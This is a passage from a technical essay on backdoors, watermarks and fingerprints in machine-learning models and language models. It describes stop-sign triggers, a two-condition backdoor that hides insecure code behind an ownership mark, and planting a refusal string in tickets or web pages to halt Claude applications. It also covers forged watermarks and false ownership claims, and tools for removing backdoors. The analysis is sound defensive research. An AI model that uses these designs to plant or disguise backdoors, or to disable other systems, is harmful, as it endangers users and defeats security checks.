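$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so } q\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 inputs without an activation, the rate of accidental activation could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 accidents a day for a service that handles a million requests a day. This rate measures the risk of accidents but is little help in identifying malice, because an attacker who intends to type the trigger personally wants it to be rare, just as an owner does.

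Comparing models can give some evidence of who inserted a behaviour. If a defender has both the original model and a derivative, and only the derivative responds to the trigger, somebody added the behaviour between the two versions. Identifying that person requires release records. Even knowing for certain who it was may not help much to tell whether the insertion was benign, because the supplier of a model can be its attacker.

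Disclosure is hard to assess because an owner can disclose that a mark exists without disclosing its trigger. Li and colleagues' *Backdoor4Good* describes beneficial triggers as typically transparent, but in its experiments the model's owner controls the triggers and end users can't see them. Most watermarks need that secrecy. An owner could still disclose the payload and the number of triggers so that a customer knows what the mark is supposed to do, but the customer would have to trust that the disclosure was complete.

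Using consent to tell a benign insertion from a malicious one requires deciding whose consent counts. A company that licenses a model may accept a watermark in the contract, but its customers and other people affected by the model's decisions never signed that contract. Even the company has not consented to a mark that controls the model if it agreed only to one that identifies it.

The most useful criterion is probably whether a third party could exploit the behaviour, because it doesn't depend on anybody's honesty. A tester who has the trigger can assess what a stranger would gain from it. If it only makes the model output a made-up word, the stranger would gain almost nothing. Without the trigger, the tester can't rule out dangerous behaviour.

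### A marked stop sign

Luo and Chow give an example of a watermark that has a benign purpose but could have a harmful effect. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model, each on its own data, and a server combines their work. Each party may plant a watermark to prove later that it contributed, which can matter for payment or shared ownership. In the example, one party's watermark uses a trigger pattern that makes the model read a stop sign as "Ahead Only".

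In their example, the party is malicious and uses the watermarking scheme as cover. But even if the party were honest, told everyone about the watermark and wanted only to be paid, the model would still misread the sign, and anybody who learned the pattern could print it on a sticker. Under a scheme like that of Adi and colleagues, the owner reveals the triggers to a judge when proving ownership, so a successful claim could make the roads more dangerous. Pedestrians would be at risk even if the other parties had consented to the watermark.

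A defender should remove this mark whatever its purpose. The owner could have chosen a trigger that works only on artificial images that no camera would capture on a road. Luo and Chow's method, Sanitizer, moves every party's trigger to such images without trying to identify which triggers were malicious.

### A secret phrase that makes a model refuse

The safety trigger in *Backdoor4Good* makes a model refuse harmful requests. It sits in the system prompt, which holds the service operator's standing instructions to the model. All four models refused in every test with the trigger and in at most 2% of tests without it.

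An attacker could use a similar phrase. If a bank uses a model to check transactions for fraud, a criminal might be able to stop the check by putting the phrase in a payment reference.

The payload alone therefore doesn't show whether this insertion is benign, but a tester who has the phrase can run two useful experiments. The tester can move the phrase from the system prompt to the user's text. If it still works there, outsiders may be able to trigger it. The tester can also combine the phrase with harmless requests to see whether it blocks those too. A phrase that works only in the operator's instructions and blocks only harmful requests is a safety control. If the phrase stops any task wherever it appears, outsiders can use it to stop the model from working, even if its maker had good intentions.

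### An innocent-looking first payload

An attacker might also give a malicious trigger a harmless reply, so that a tester who finds it mistakes it for a watermark. The access key in *Backdoor4Good* has roughly this structure. Its trigger makes the model print a notice that medical access has been granted, then give a privileged answer instead of a cautious referral. A tester who recorded only the notice would miss the privileged answer.

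An attacker could hide the harm behind another condition. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be two triggers, and let the planted response be

$$
\text{response}=\begin{cases}\text{a line naming the supplier} & \text{if only } t_1 \text{ is present,}\\ \text{insecure code} & \text{if } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \text{ are both present.}\end{cases}
$$

Someone who finds $t_1$ sees a normal ownership mark, perhaps one the supplier has declared. Finding $t_2$ takes another search, which may be as hard as the first. Nobody seems to have published an experiment with exactly this design, but nothing in the training method prevents it, since the attacker only has to add examples with both triggers.

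A defender can make the trick harder by testing a declared trigger inside many kinds of request and reading the whole reply each time. A plain watermark should give the same short answer in all of them. If the rest of the reply changes, or the mark appears with a change in which requests the model refuses, the declared purpose doesn't explain the behaviour. This test catches careless designs like the access key, but it won't catch a rare $t_2$.

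### A supplier's mark that also gives control

A supplier could deliver a model with an undisclosed mark whose secret key also lets the supplier change the model's answers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) shows how close marking and tampering are by using cryptographic backdoors for an attack by a dishonest trainer, ownership watermarking, user authentication and leak tracing. In the authentication scheme, a user must supply a secret key to get the model's true predictions. To trace leaks, the owner gives each authorised user a different signature and later tests which user's trigger set works on the leaked copy.

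A customer who agreed to the authentication scheme has bought a model with access control, but one who was never told about it has a model that somebody else can steer or switch off. The supplier may have meant only to protect its property, in which case the backdoor isn't malicious in the strict sense. The customer still has the same reason to remove it, because an employee could misuse the key or a thief could steal it.

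The control also adds nothing to the proof of ownership, because a harmless reply would prove the same thing. This suggests that a defender can test any declared mark by checking whether its payload does more than the mark's stated purpose requires. The defender doesn't need to know what the supplier intended.

### Public test strings

Some planted responses are public. An earlier version of Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* offered a long test string that forced Claude to refuse. Claude normally delivers its text piece by piece, and separate programs called classifiers can stop it partway if they detect a breach of Anthropic's policies. Developers could use the string, instead of a harmful request, to test whether their applications coped with a sudden stop.

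The string is plainly benign by most of the criteria. Its maker published it, developers used it willingly, and nobody would type it by accident. It may have acted on the classifiers rather than the model's weights, since the page lists refusals by the classifiers separately from refusals by the model itself. If so, cleaning the weights would not have affected it.

Third parties could exploit the magic string that made Claude refuse. As Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, an attacker could put the string in a support ticket, a document or a log file, and any Claude application that read it would stop. The application would keep refusing until somebody removed the text from the conversation. *Blocking Claude* describes putting the string on web pages to turn Claude away, which worked in the author's tests only when the page formatted it as code. Frichette reports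 that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and Anthropic's page no longer includes it.

The EICAR file, which people use to check antivirus software, is a comparable case. It consists of 68 printable characters and does nothing except display its own name, but most antivirus programs react to it as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

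The EICAR string must come at the start of a file, and only whitespace may follow it, up to a total length of 128 characters. A scanner that follows this definition shouldn't react if someone inserts the string into the middle of a long report. Anthropic's string, however, could work when inserted into a longer text that someone else wrote.

EICAR adopted the strict definition of its test file in 2003, after attackers had abused the looser one. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) describes a computer worm that began with the test file's 68 characters, followed by its own code. Many antivirus products labelled the worm as the harmless test file, so the innocent first payload disguised the malicious one.

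EICAR could rule out extra content in its test file because a file has an end, and a scanner can check that nothing follows the permitted characters. A defender can't check a model's weights this way. Testing can confirm that a declared trigger produces its declared reply, but not that the same training planted nothing else. AMTSO also warns that a scanner's reaction to the EICAR file doesn't prove that it can detect any real virus. Similarly, a backdoor detector that finds a published test backdoor has only been shown to find that one.

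### Forged dataset watermarks

People can fake authorship because it depends on outside evidence. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) study watermarks in public image collections. The owner adds a pattern to some of the pictures, relabels them with a target class and publishes the collection. A model trained on it learns to give the target class whenever the pattern appears.

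To check a suspect model, the owner takes pairs of images, with and without the pattern. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that the model gives the target class with the pattern, and $p$ the probability without it. A statistical test then asks whether, on average,

$$\tilde p>p+\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is usually 0.2. If the answer is yes at the 5% significance level, the owner concludes that the suspect used the data.

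Li and colleagues examine what the accused could do after the owner sues. Because the collection is public, the accused can search it for odd pictures and recover the pattern. The accused then trains a small network, the forger, to produce a different-looking pattern that triggers the same response from the model. In the paper's experiments, the forged patterns passed the ownership test with the same statistical significance as the originals.

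They argue that this rebuttal would invalidate the owner's evidence and clear the accused, which seems too strong. The model still responds to the original pattern in the owner's collection, and the accused would have to explain why. But the forgery does mean that having a pattern that controls the model no longer shows who planted it, because both sides can now produce one and the evidence that Li and colleagues have the owner bring to court includes nothing dated.

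### False claims against independent models

A dishonest accuser can even claim a model that has nothing to do with them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, give the judge more to check than Adi and colleagues did. Both the accuser's own model and the suspect's must give enough of the planted labels. The accuser's commitment must cover their identity and model as well as the trigger set, and it must predate any commitment by the suspect.

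The attack uses *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $y'$, the accuser looks for the change

$$r=\arg\min_r\;\mathcal L\big(F(x+r),\,y'\big)+\alpha\lVert r\rVert,$$

where $F$ is the accuser's own model, $\mathcal L$ is small when the model gives the label $y'$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. Such images often fool other models trained for the same task. An honest owner in Adi and colleagues' scheme picks strange images and trains the model to mislabel them. The dishonest accuser plants nothing and instead picks images that most models will mislabel anyway.

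The accuser needs data similar to the suspect's training data but doesn't need access to the suspect's model, which may not exist yet. The accuser can therefore publish the commitment first and pass every check. Liu and colleagues report that their false claims succeeded against all five schemes they tested, including Adi and colleagues' scheme and the entangled watermarks. One of the models they falsely claimed to own was the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

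This undermines the earlier calculation of false matches, which gave an unrelated ten-class model a one-in-ten chance of matching on each image. That figure holds only if the owner chose the labels at random, without regard to what other models would predict. Suppose an unrelated model has a 90% chance of giving the accuser's label on each image, and the judge requires at least 80% of the labels to match. The false claim then succeeds with probability 93% on 10 images and 99.9% on 100, so requiring more images helps the accuser.

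Raising the threshold makes false accusations harder, but it also protects thieves, whose altered copies may fall below it. A better safeguard is to test the accuser's trigger set on several models that everyone agrees are unrelated. If those models also give the planted labels, the set is not evidence against the suspect. Liu and colleagues' judge has to fix one threshold for all claims in advance, and does not test each trigger set in this way.

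Intrinsic fingerprints have the same weakness, although their owners plant nothing. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a developer who registers fraudulent test samples and later uses them to claim somebody else's model. In tests on three fingerprinting methods, this attack made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

Language-model watermarks aren't automatically safe either. In Chain & Hash, a hash picks the answer to each question from a list of 256, and two matches out of ten questions are enough to establish ownership. A dishonest owner could write ten questions that nearly every model answers with the same short phrases, and put those phrases on the list. Each hash then has a 1 in 256 chance of picking the answer that models already give. Rewording the questions until two of the ten hashes do so should take about 1,500 attempts, and the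 owner could make them all before any suspect model exists. Testing the questions on unrelated models would expose this trick too.

### What a dated commitment can prove

A commitment with a reliable date shows that somebody had fixed particular contents by that day and hasn't changed them since. If it covers the maker's name and the model as well as the triggers, nobody else can open it as their own. This defeats a forger who starts after seeing the model or the lawsuit, because the forger's commitment will have a later date. Liu and colleagues built dated commitments into their procedure partly for this reason.

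An early commitment date doesn't show that the person planted anything, because a false accuser can also have an early commitment that opens correctly. Evidence of planting has to show that the marked model gives the committed answers and the version before marking doesn't. An accuser could doctor the earlier version by training it not to give those answers on the chosen images, so the judge should run the comparison on models that the accuser didn't make.

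A dated commitment also doesn't show that a payload is harmless, because an attacker can commit to a malicious trigger as easily as an owner can commit to a watermark. A defender can't tell from a sealed commitment which behaviour to spare, and opening it reveals only the triggers it contains. A supplier could commit to ten ordinary watermark pairs and omit an eleventh, harmful trigger, and all ten would still verify. *Backdoor4Good*, by Li and colleagues, calls for future research on tools that compare a model's actual triggers with its declared ones. If a backdoor is provably undetectable, no efficient tool of this kind can guarantee that the declared list is complete.

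## Removing backdoors while keeping proof of origin

A defender usually can't tell from a model's weights which hidden behaviour belongs to the owner, but removing backdoors doesn't have to destroy the owner's evidence. A removal method might break malicious backdoors and happen to leave the watermark working. The parties might control who plants marks and when, for instance by cleaning the model before the owner watermarks it again. Or the owner might rely on evidence that nobody planted, such as similarity between two models' weights.

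### Flushing backdoors out with harmless data

Rachapudi and colleagues designed BackFlush, published in May 2026, to remove unknown backdoors and spare the watermark. It begins with the detection test from the previous section, which compares the suspect model with a clean baseline and flags the suspect if

$$\ell_{\text{clean}}-\ell_{\text{suspect}}>\tau,$$

where $\ell$ is the initial loss in training on a new trigger and $\tau$ is a threshold. The idea is that a model that already links triggers to payloads picks up another link more easily. In the experiment, on Llama-3.2-1B, the two losses soon converged, so only the first few training steps are informative.

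The defender then cleans a flagged model in two phases:

1. Train it on ordinary data and auxiliary data together. Rachapudi and colleagues used trivia questions as the ordinary data and science exam questions as the auxiliary data. Neither set contains triggers.
2. Make the model unlearn the auxiliary data while it continues to train on the ordinary data.

Unlearning the science questions also weakened the older backdoors. Locphylax relies on a similar effect but adds new triggers, while BackFlush adds only harmless questions. The BackFlush paper reports the effect as an observation and doesn't explain why unlearning science questions should weaken an unrelated trigger.

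The unlearning method strongly affects the watermark. Rachapudi and colleagues first tried gradient ascent on the auxiliary answers. The loss can then grow without limit, so training has no natural stopping point. This method removed both the backdoors and the watermark.

Their alternative works on the model's activations. For an auxiliary question, let $h_0$ be the last layer's activations at the start of the second phase, averaged over the text, and let $h$ be the same average as training proceeds. The rotation loss is

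$$\mathcal L_{\text{rotate}}=1-\cos(h,-h_0).$$

It equals 2 while $h$ still points in its original direction, 1 after a quarter turn and 0 once $h$ points the opposite way. The pressure on the weights then stops. In the experiment this took about 100 batches. (The paper calls the technique RoPE, an abbreviation that normally stands for an unrelated way of encoding word positions.)

Rachapudi and colleagues attribute the watermark's survival to the limited size of this loss. That is plausible, but they did not try stopping gradient ascent early. That test would show whether the rotation itself protects the watermark or whether any milder unlearning would preserve it too.

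### How BackFlush compares with earlier defences

On Mistral-7B, the rotation version of BackFlush cut the attack success rate from 93.6% to 0.98% and kept the watermark. The gradient-ascent version cut the rate to 1.36% but lost the watermark. Five earlier defences also lost the watermark, and left attack success rates of 20% to 47%. BEEAR and Locphylax were the only earlier defences that kept the watermark, but they removed the backdoors less completely than BackFlush.

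The table gives attack success rates in percent for all three models. The paper measured perplexity on short children's stories, and lower is better.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity, Mistral-7B | Watermark kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.6 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 5.7 | Yes |
| SANDE | 47.1 | 49.0 | 57.2 | 9.2 | No |
| W2SDefense | 44.4 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 11.6 | No |
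| Information Conflicts | 35.8 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 8.4 | No |
| Fine-Mixing | 27.8 | 27.1 | 35.1 | 16.1 | No |
| Model-Merging | 20.2 | 25.1 | 27.2 | 15.1 | No |
| BEEAR | 30.5 | 33.5 | 30.0 | 10.6 | Yes |
| Locphylax | 13.3 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 10.6 | Yes |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 10.5 | No |
| BackFlush, rotation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.4 | Yes |

Four of the five defences that lost the watermark draw on other models. Fine-Mixing, Model-Merging and Information Conflicts merge the suspect model's weights with others, and W2SDefense trains the suspect model to imitate a clean one. They may have lost the watermark by replacing the weights that carried it. If so, their failure is weak evidence that methods that work only on the original weights would lose it too.

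Locphylax also did worse here than in tests by its designers, Lin and colleagues, who reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%. The tasks differ, so both sets of figures could be right. Both phases of BackFlush include fine-tuning on trivia questions, but the comparison has no run of plain fine-tuning on the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from flushing.

### Weak points in the evidence

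The watermark check returns only a yes or a no. Suppose an owner has ten secret queries and accepts two matches as proof, as in Chain & Hash. If cleaning broke eight of the ten marks, the check would still return "yes", although two matches are much weaker evidence than ten. The next customer's fine-tuning could easily break the other two. A verification rate before and after cleaning would have shown how much of the watermark was lost.

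It is also unclear what kind of watermark survived. The paper's introduction describes watermarks as triggers with licensing messages as payloads, but the schemes it reviews mostly mark generated text. It never names the scheme used in the experiments. If that scheme was an output watermark, with no trigger, its survival would not show that BackFlush can remove one planted conditional behaviour while keeping another.

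The description of the models is inconsistent too. The text names versions of Llama and Qwen with about 1 billion weights, while the results table lists versions with 7 to 8 billion. Only Mistral-7B appears in both places.

Detection requires a clean baseline model, which many defenders don't have, and those with a clean model of the same type could often just use that one. A defender without a baseline could skip detection and clean every model. This would degrade them only modestly if the perplexity figures hold up, since the rotation version raised Mistral's perplexity only from 5.7 to 6.4.

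It is unclear whether the detector would also flag a harmless watermark. Rachapudi and colleagues assume that every model receives a watermark from its maker at creation. If their clean baseline had one, a watermark alone evidently didn't lower the loss as much as a backdoor did. But one backdoor lowered the loss about as much as nine, which suggests that a single planted link produces the full effect. A watermark of the same kind should then have lowered the baseline's loss too, closing the gap between the baseline and the backdoored models.

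Perhaps the baseline had no watermark, and the detector might well flag a model that has one. Or perhaps the watermark works differently from a backdoor, which would make sparing it less impressive. Testing a model that contains only a watermark would show which explanation is right. Using a less familiar trigger would also help, because the nine backdoors and the new one came from the same set of synthetic examples. The suspect model may have started with a lower loss partly because it had already been trained on similar ones.

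The most serious omission is a test against an attacker who imitates the watermark. BackFlush receives no information about which hidden behaviour is the owner's, so the watermark must have survived for some reason other than its purpose. One possible reason is timing, because the maker marks the model at the start, the attacker adds backdoors later, and the effects of later training may be easier to remove. If so, a dishonest maker could protect a backdoor by planting it at the start. A researcher could test this by planting a harmful payload with the watermark's own method, at the same stage of training, and then running BackFlush. If the payload survived, attackers could keep their backdoors from being removed by planting them the same way.

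For now, BackFlush is a promising result on one unidentified watermark. It does not show that a tool can recognise legitimate marks.

A defender can remove a backdoor and keep the watermark more reliably if the owner shares the watermark's secret triggers and answers. The defender could add these pairs to the clean data, so that every step of retraining also reinforces the watermark. But a customer who knows the pairs can also erase the watermark or pass the pairs on to a thief, so the owner has to trust the customer.

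### Confining marks to harmless inputs

Sanitizer, the 2024 method by Luo and Chow for federated learning, lets all the parties (called clients) mark the shared model as usual and then moves every trigger to artificial images. The clients send updated models to the server over many rounds, and the server does the work in stages:

1. It trains a copy of each client's model to misclassify a small set of clean images until ordinary accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Planted responses tend to survive this. The neurons whose weights change most are usually the ones connected with the backdoor, so the server extracts them as a small network.
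2. It reconstructs the likely trigger from that small network, in the manner of Neural Cleanse, and spreads the work over successive rounds.
3. It prunes the backdoor neurons from the client's model before combining the models for the next round.
4. After the last round, it trains the shared model to ignore each trigger on natural images and to respond to it on artificial ones. Each client gets its own set, such as unnatural pictures in one colour.

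If $t_k$ is client $k$'s trigger, $x$ a natural image with correct label $y$, and $u$ one of the client's artificial images, the goal is

$$f(x\oplus t_k)=y\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(u\oplus t_k)=y_k,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the trigger to the image and $y_k$ is the planted label. A sticker on a stop sign should then have no effect, but the client can still demonstrate the mark.

Separate backgrounds also prevent collisions. If two clients choose similar triggers with different labels, the shared model may learn neither. With Sanitizer, the same pattern can produce different labels on different clients' images. Luo and Chow report near-perfect verification of clients' contributions. The method used 85% less graphics memory than reconstructing every trigger from the full models in each round, and took at most a fifth of the time.

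The server has to be honest because it sees the clients' models, reconstructs their triggers and makes the last change to the weights. A dishonest server could claim a client's mark as its own, leave a favoured client's backdoor in place or add its own. Luo and Chow assume that the clients jointly employ a trustworthy server. This assumption may suit a group of hospitals with a contract, but someone who downloads a finished model has no such server to rely on.

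Sanitizer also depends on reconstructing the triggers, which is still an unsolved problem for language models. Sanitizer makes the marks safer, but there is no reason to expect it to make them more durable. A thief can still try to remove the relocated backdoor, and a filter that rejects unnatural images would probably catch the owner's queries.

### Cleaning first and marking afterwards

With an ordinary licensed model, the parties could separate backdoor removal from watermarking. The customer would run the most thorough removal method available, without trying to preserve the watermark, and the owner would then add a new watermark to the cleaned weights. The nearest published example is Sanitizer's last stage, which restores the marks after pruning. Adding a watermark takes little data or computing time.

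Whoever changes the weights last could plant something else. If the owner adds the watermark, the customer receives weights that another party altered after the safety check, which is the problem the cleaning was supposed to solve. Cleaning them again could damage the new watermark. The proofs about undetectable backdoors also rule out a general test that could certify the returned model as safe.

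The customer could add the mark instead, using questions and answers supplied by the owner. The customer would then know exactly which examples went into the model, but would also know the secret, so the mark would no longer protect the owner against that customer. Alternatively, a neutral company could receive the cleaned weights and the owner's secret question-and-answer pairs, add the mark and return the model. Both sides would have to trust that company, and the owner would have to publish a new dated commitment for the new mark.

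Re-marking works only for customers who come back to the model's provider. It does not help against a thief, who will clean the model and keep it, and it is hardly practical for an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Evidence that nobody planted

Removing a backdoor changes how a model responds to a trigger, but it normally leaves most of what the model learned in place. An owner may therefore be able to recognise a cleaned copy from its weights or from the way it processes text. The owner doesn't have to plant this evidence, so the defender can remove every conditional behaviour without deliberately altering it.

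The simplest way to compare two models is to measure how closely their corresponding weights point in the same direction. Independently trained models score near zero. A thief can easily defeat this simple comparison by reordering the neurons and making matching changes in the next layer. The model still computes exactly the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the original's.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, avoid this problem by measuring how much each layer changes the model's activations. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the activations for the last token of an input before layer $l$. Their method, TrFP, records three numbers at each layer:

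$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert},\qquad \delta^{(l)}=\rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)},\qquad e^{(l)}=\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(0)}\rVert.$$

The first is the relative size of the layer's change, the second is the difference from the layer before, and the third is the total distance from the starting point. If $h^{(l)}$ has length 10 and the layer moves it by 2, then $\rho^{(l)}=0.2$. Reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its length, so reordering the neurons leaves all three numbers unchanged.

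The owner calculates these numbers for 200 secret inputs, subtracts the average at each layer and puts the three measures on a common scale. A similarity score of at least 0.5 between two models' fingerprints counts as evidence of common origin.

Tang and colleagues compared TrFP with five other methods on 56 models from seven families, using a threshold of 0.5 for every method. One of the five comes from *AttnDiff* (2026), which warns that intrinsic signals can be brittle under pruning, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and preference training.

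| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, directly | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that resist reordering | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations along chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| *AttnDiff* | Changes in attention | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

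REEF did not identify any of the 672 unrelated pairs as unrelated, partly because its similarity measure gives two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 when there are 200 inputs and 8,192 activations per input. A standard correction lowers that score to 0.001. But even after the correction, seven unrelated trained models had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for untrained models with the same architectures. Models trained on similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways, regardless of who trained them.

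Using a single threshold understates how well some of these methods can perform. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average score of 0.988 and unrelated pairs 0.751, so it would probably have performed much better with a higher threshold.

TrFP gave scores close to 1 for six models that other developers had trained further from Llama-2-7B, including versions for code, mathematics and Chinese. Its scores also stayed stable on heavily pruned versions, where comparing weights directly almost completely failed. Tang and colleagues report that it withstood a thief who knew the method and tried to lower the score, as long as the test inputs stayed secret.

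Attacking a different kind of fingerprint also seems to damage the stolen model. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of attention weights, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. When an attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to change this fingerprint, the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after the training had badly damaged the model.

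None of these experiments used a backdoor removal tool. Most such tools fine-tune, prune or merge a model, and usually change it less than turning a general model into a specialist in code does, so the fingerprints would probably survive ordinary cleaning. But merging in a large share of another model's weights could make the result less clear, and a customer who trained a new model on the old one's answers would leave few weights to compare. The provable cleaning method by Goldwasser and colleagues erases intrinsic fingerprints along with everything else, but it doesn't apply to today's language models.

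*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods developed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images.

A planted watermark can be different in every customer's copy, but an intrinsic fingerprint, which relies on resemblance between models, mostly identifies a family. If a company fine-tunes Llama and sells the result, its model will resemble thousands of other Llama derivatives. A match then shows that the suspect model descends from Llama, but not necessarily from the company's version. This is less of a problem for the developer who trained the original model.

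### Lineage tests on published models

Companies that use other people's models have begun to need the same evidence. Cisco has released a Model Provenance Kit, which compares five features of two models' weights, such as the geometry of their word embeddings and the values in their normalization layers. A customer can use it to compare two models or to search about 150 base models for a model's likely ancestors. The kit doesn't need to send the models any inputs, and neither does the method in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which also compares stored weights.

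The kit made four mistakes on 111 test pairs of models, about half of them related. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), its precision was 98.1% and its recall 94.6%. These rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed (quantised) derivative.

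The kit falsely linked one of 56 unrelated pairs. At that rate, a search through 150 base models would produce two or three false links for every model checked. The test pairs were deliberately difficult, so the real rate may be lower, but a match from a broad search needs further checking. The kit also classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related before it compares their weights. Cisco points out that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights, so an owner making an accusation should rely on the weight comparison.

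*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the weight comparison to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen. It examined each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184 models. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue, but 20.9% of the neighbours of Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry and none of the neighbours of those built on Llama. A second method, developed by the company VAIL, compares the scores that models assign to possible next tokens. It ranked the three groups of Nemotron models in the same order.

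The two methods disagreed about Nemotron models that NVIDIA had trained from scratch. The weight comparison found no unusual closeness to Qwen, but VAIL's method found some, possibly because NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues can't rule out other explanations. Models that share a teacher can behave similarly, so similar behaviour alone doesn't establish inherited weights, which an owner who alleges theft has to show. Chang and colleagues treat similarity of either kind as a reason to investigate, not as proof of descent.

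Weights can also preserve traces of the random numbers that training started from. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) uses these traces mainly to identify the chips companies used to create their models. It also found that Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same random seed as Kimi K3, and may be K3 with further training. For each of six models, the strongest evidence was at least 49 standard deviations above chance, while the best accidental match in the whole search should reach about eight. But two separate training runs could start from the same seed, so a shared seed doesn't by itself prove that anyone copied the trained weights.

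### Suspects behind an API

All the weight comparisons fail if the owner can't get the stolen model's weights. A thief who lets people query the model only through an online API exposes only its replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes fingerprinting through an API as clearly less reliable than fingerprinting with the weights, because replies vary more than parameters do. VAIL's method falls between the two, since it needs the model's full output scores and many services return only text.

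*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts that make a model and its descendants prefer one word to another. A long list of these preferences forms the fingerprint. A thief who knew the prompts and word pairs could evade detection completely by fine-tuning the model to reverse the preferences. When the thief knew only the general method, nearly all the stolen models remained detectable. The evidence therefore depends on keeping the prompts secret, as it does with a planted watermark.

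A thief can also spot and filter artificial prompts of this sort, as Nasery and colleagues showed. *EverTracer* (2025) adds that small changes to the wording can stop them working. Owners could instead ask ordinary questions and look for a characteristic style of answer, but *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) notes that this approach can fail after fine-tuning.

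As a compromise, the same paper discusses training a statistical bias into everything the model writes. The owner can check for the bias through an API without a secret trigger, so there is no link between a trigger and an answer for a backdoor removal tool to break. But the bias is still deliberately added, and further training may wear it away, as it did with the open-weight text watermarks that researchers have tested.

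### Signed files and locked hardware

A maker can also sign a hash of the weights $W$. The signature shows that the weights are exactly the ones the maker signed, but not that they are free of backdoors.

Any cleaning changes the hash and makes the signature invalid for the new file. The customer can repair the record by signing a statement that links the two versions:

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{customer}}\big(H(W),\,H(W'),\,\text{method}\big),$$

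where $H$ is the hash function and $W'$ the cleaned weights. A later buyer can then follow the chain from the cleaned model back to the maker. This suits lawful users well, because they can remove everything hidden in the weights and still document where the model came from. The statement is only as reliable as the customer who signs it, unless someone repeats the cleaning or compares the two sets of weights. Many model repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of this kind, as Help Net Security reports.

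A thief will discard the signature, but a dated signature or commitment still makes the weight comparisons more useful in a dispute. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show who copied whom. If one party can open a commitment to its weights made before the other model appeared, that party very probably had them first. A false accuser can prepare trigger images in advance, but not weights that match a model nobody has trained yet.

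Hardware can restrict the use of model weights before anyone steals them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE. The model's builder encrypts the weights and sets conditions for running them. When a customer starts the model, the processor produces signed evidence of the hardware and the program in use. A separate service releases the decryption key only if that evidence meets the builder's conditions.

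OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tests the logic but not the chips. Pogorelec notes that the scheme also can't distinguish a properly used signing key from one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

A customer can't remove backdoors from locked weights because they can't decrypt them. The supplier could approve a cleaning program to run inside the protected environment, but the customer would then need the supplier's permission to remove any backdoors the supplier had planted.

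The table shows what each kind of evidence can do for an owner, but not how much weight a court would give it.

| Evidence | Works through an API? | Works after fine-tuning? | Works against a thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that bring out a model's quirks | Yes | Sometimes | Only if the queries stay secret and pass the thief's filters |
| Changes from layer to layer (TrFP) | No | Yes, in tests | Yes, if the owner can get the weights and the test inputs stay secret |
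| Direct comparison of weights | No | Usually, but less well after heavy retraining | Only if the method allows for reordered neurons |
| Lineage test with Cisco's kit | No | Yes, in tests | Not after extreme restructuring |
| Signed model files | No | Only with a signed record of each change | No, because the thief can discard the signature |
| Hardware-bound custody | No, because it doesn't identify suspect models | No, for the same reason | It can prevent some thefts but can't prove one afterwards |

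## Who may plant and who may remove: the policy choices

When a customer cleans a model and an ownership watermark disappears, the owner bears the whole loss and may never hear about it. A rule or contract could make the customer take that loss into account, but a badly written one would also stop customers from removing real attacks.

### Who gains and who pays

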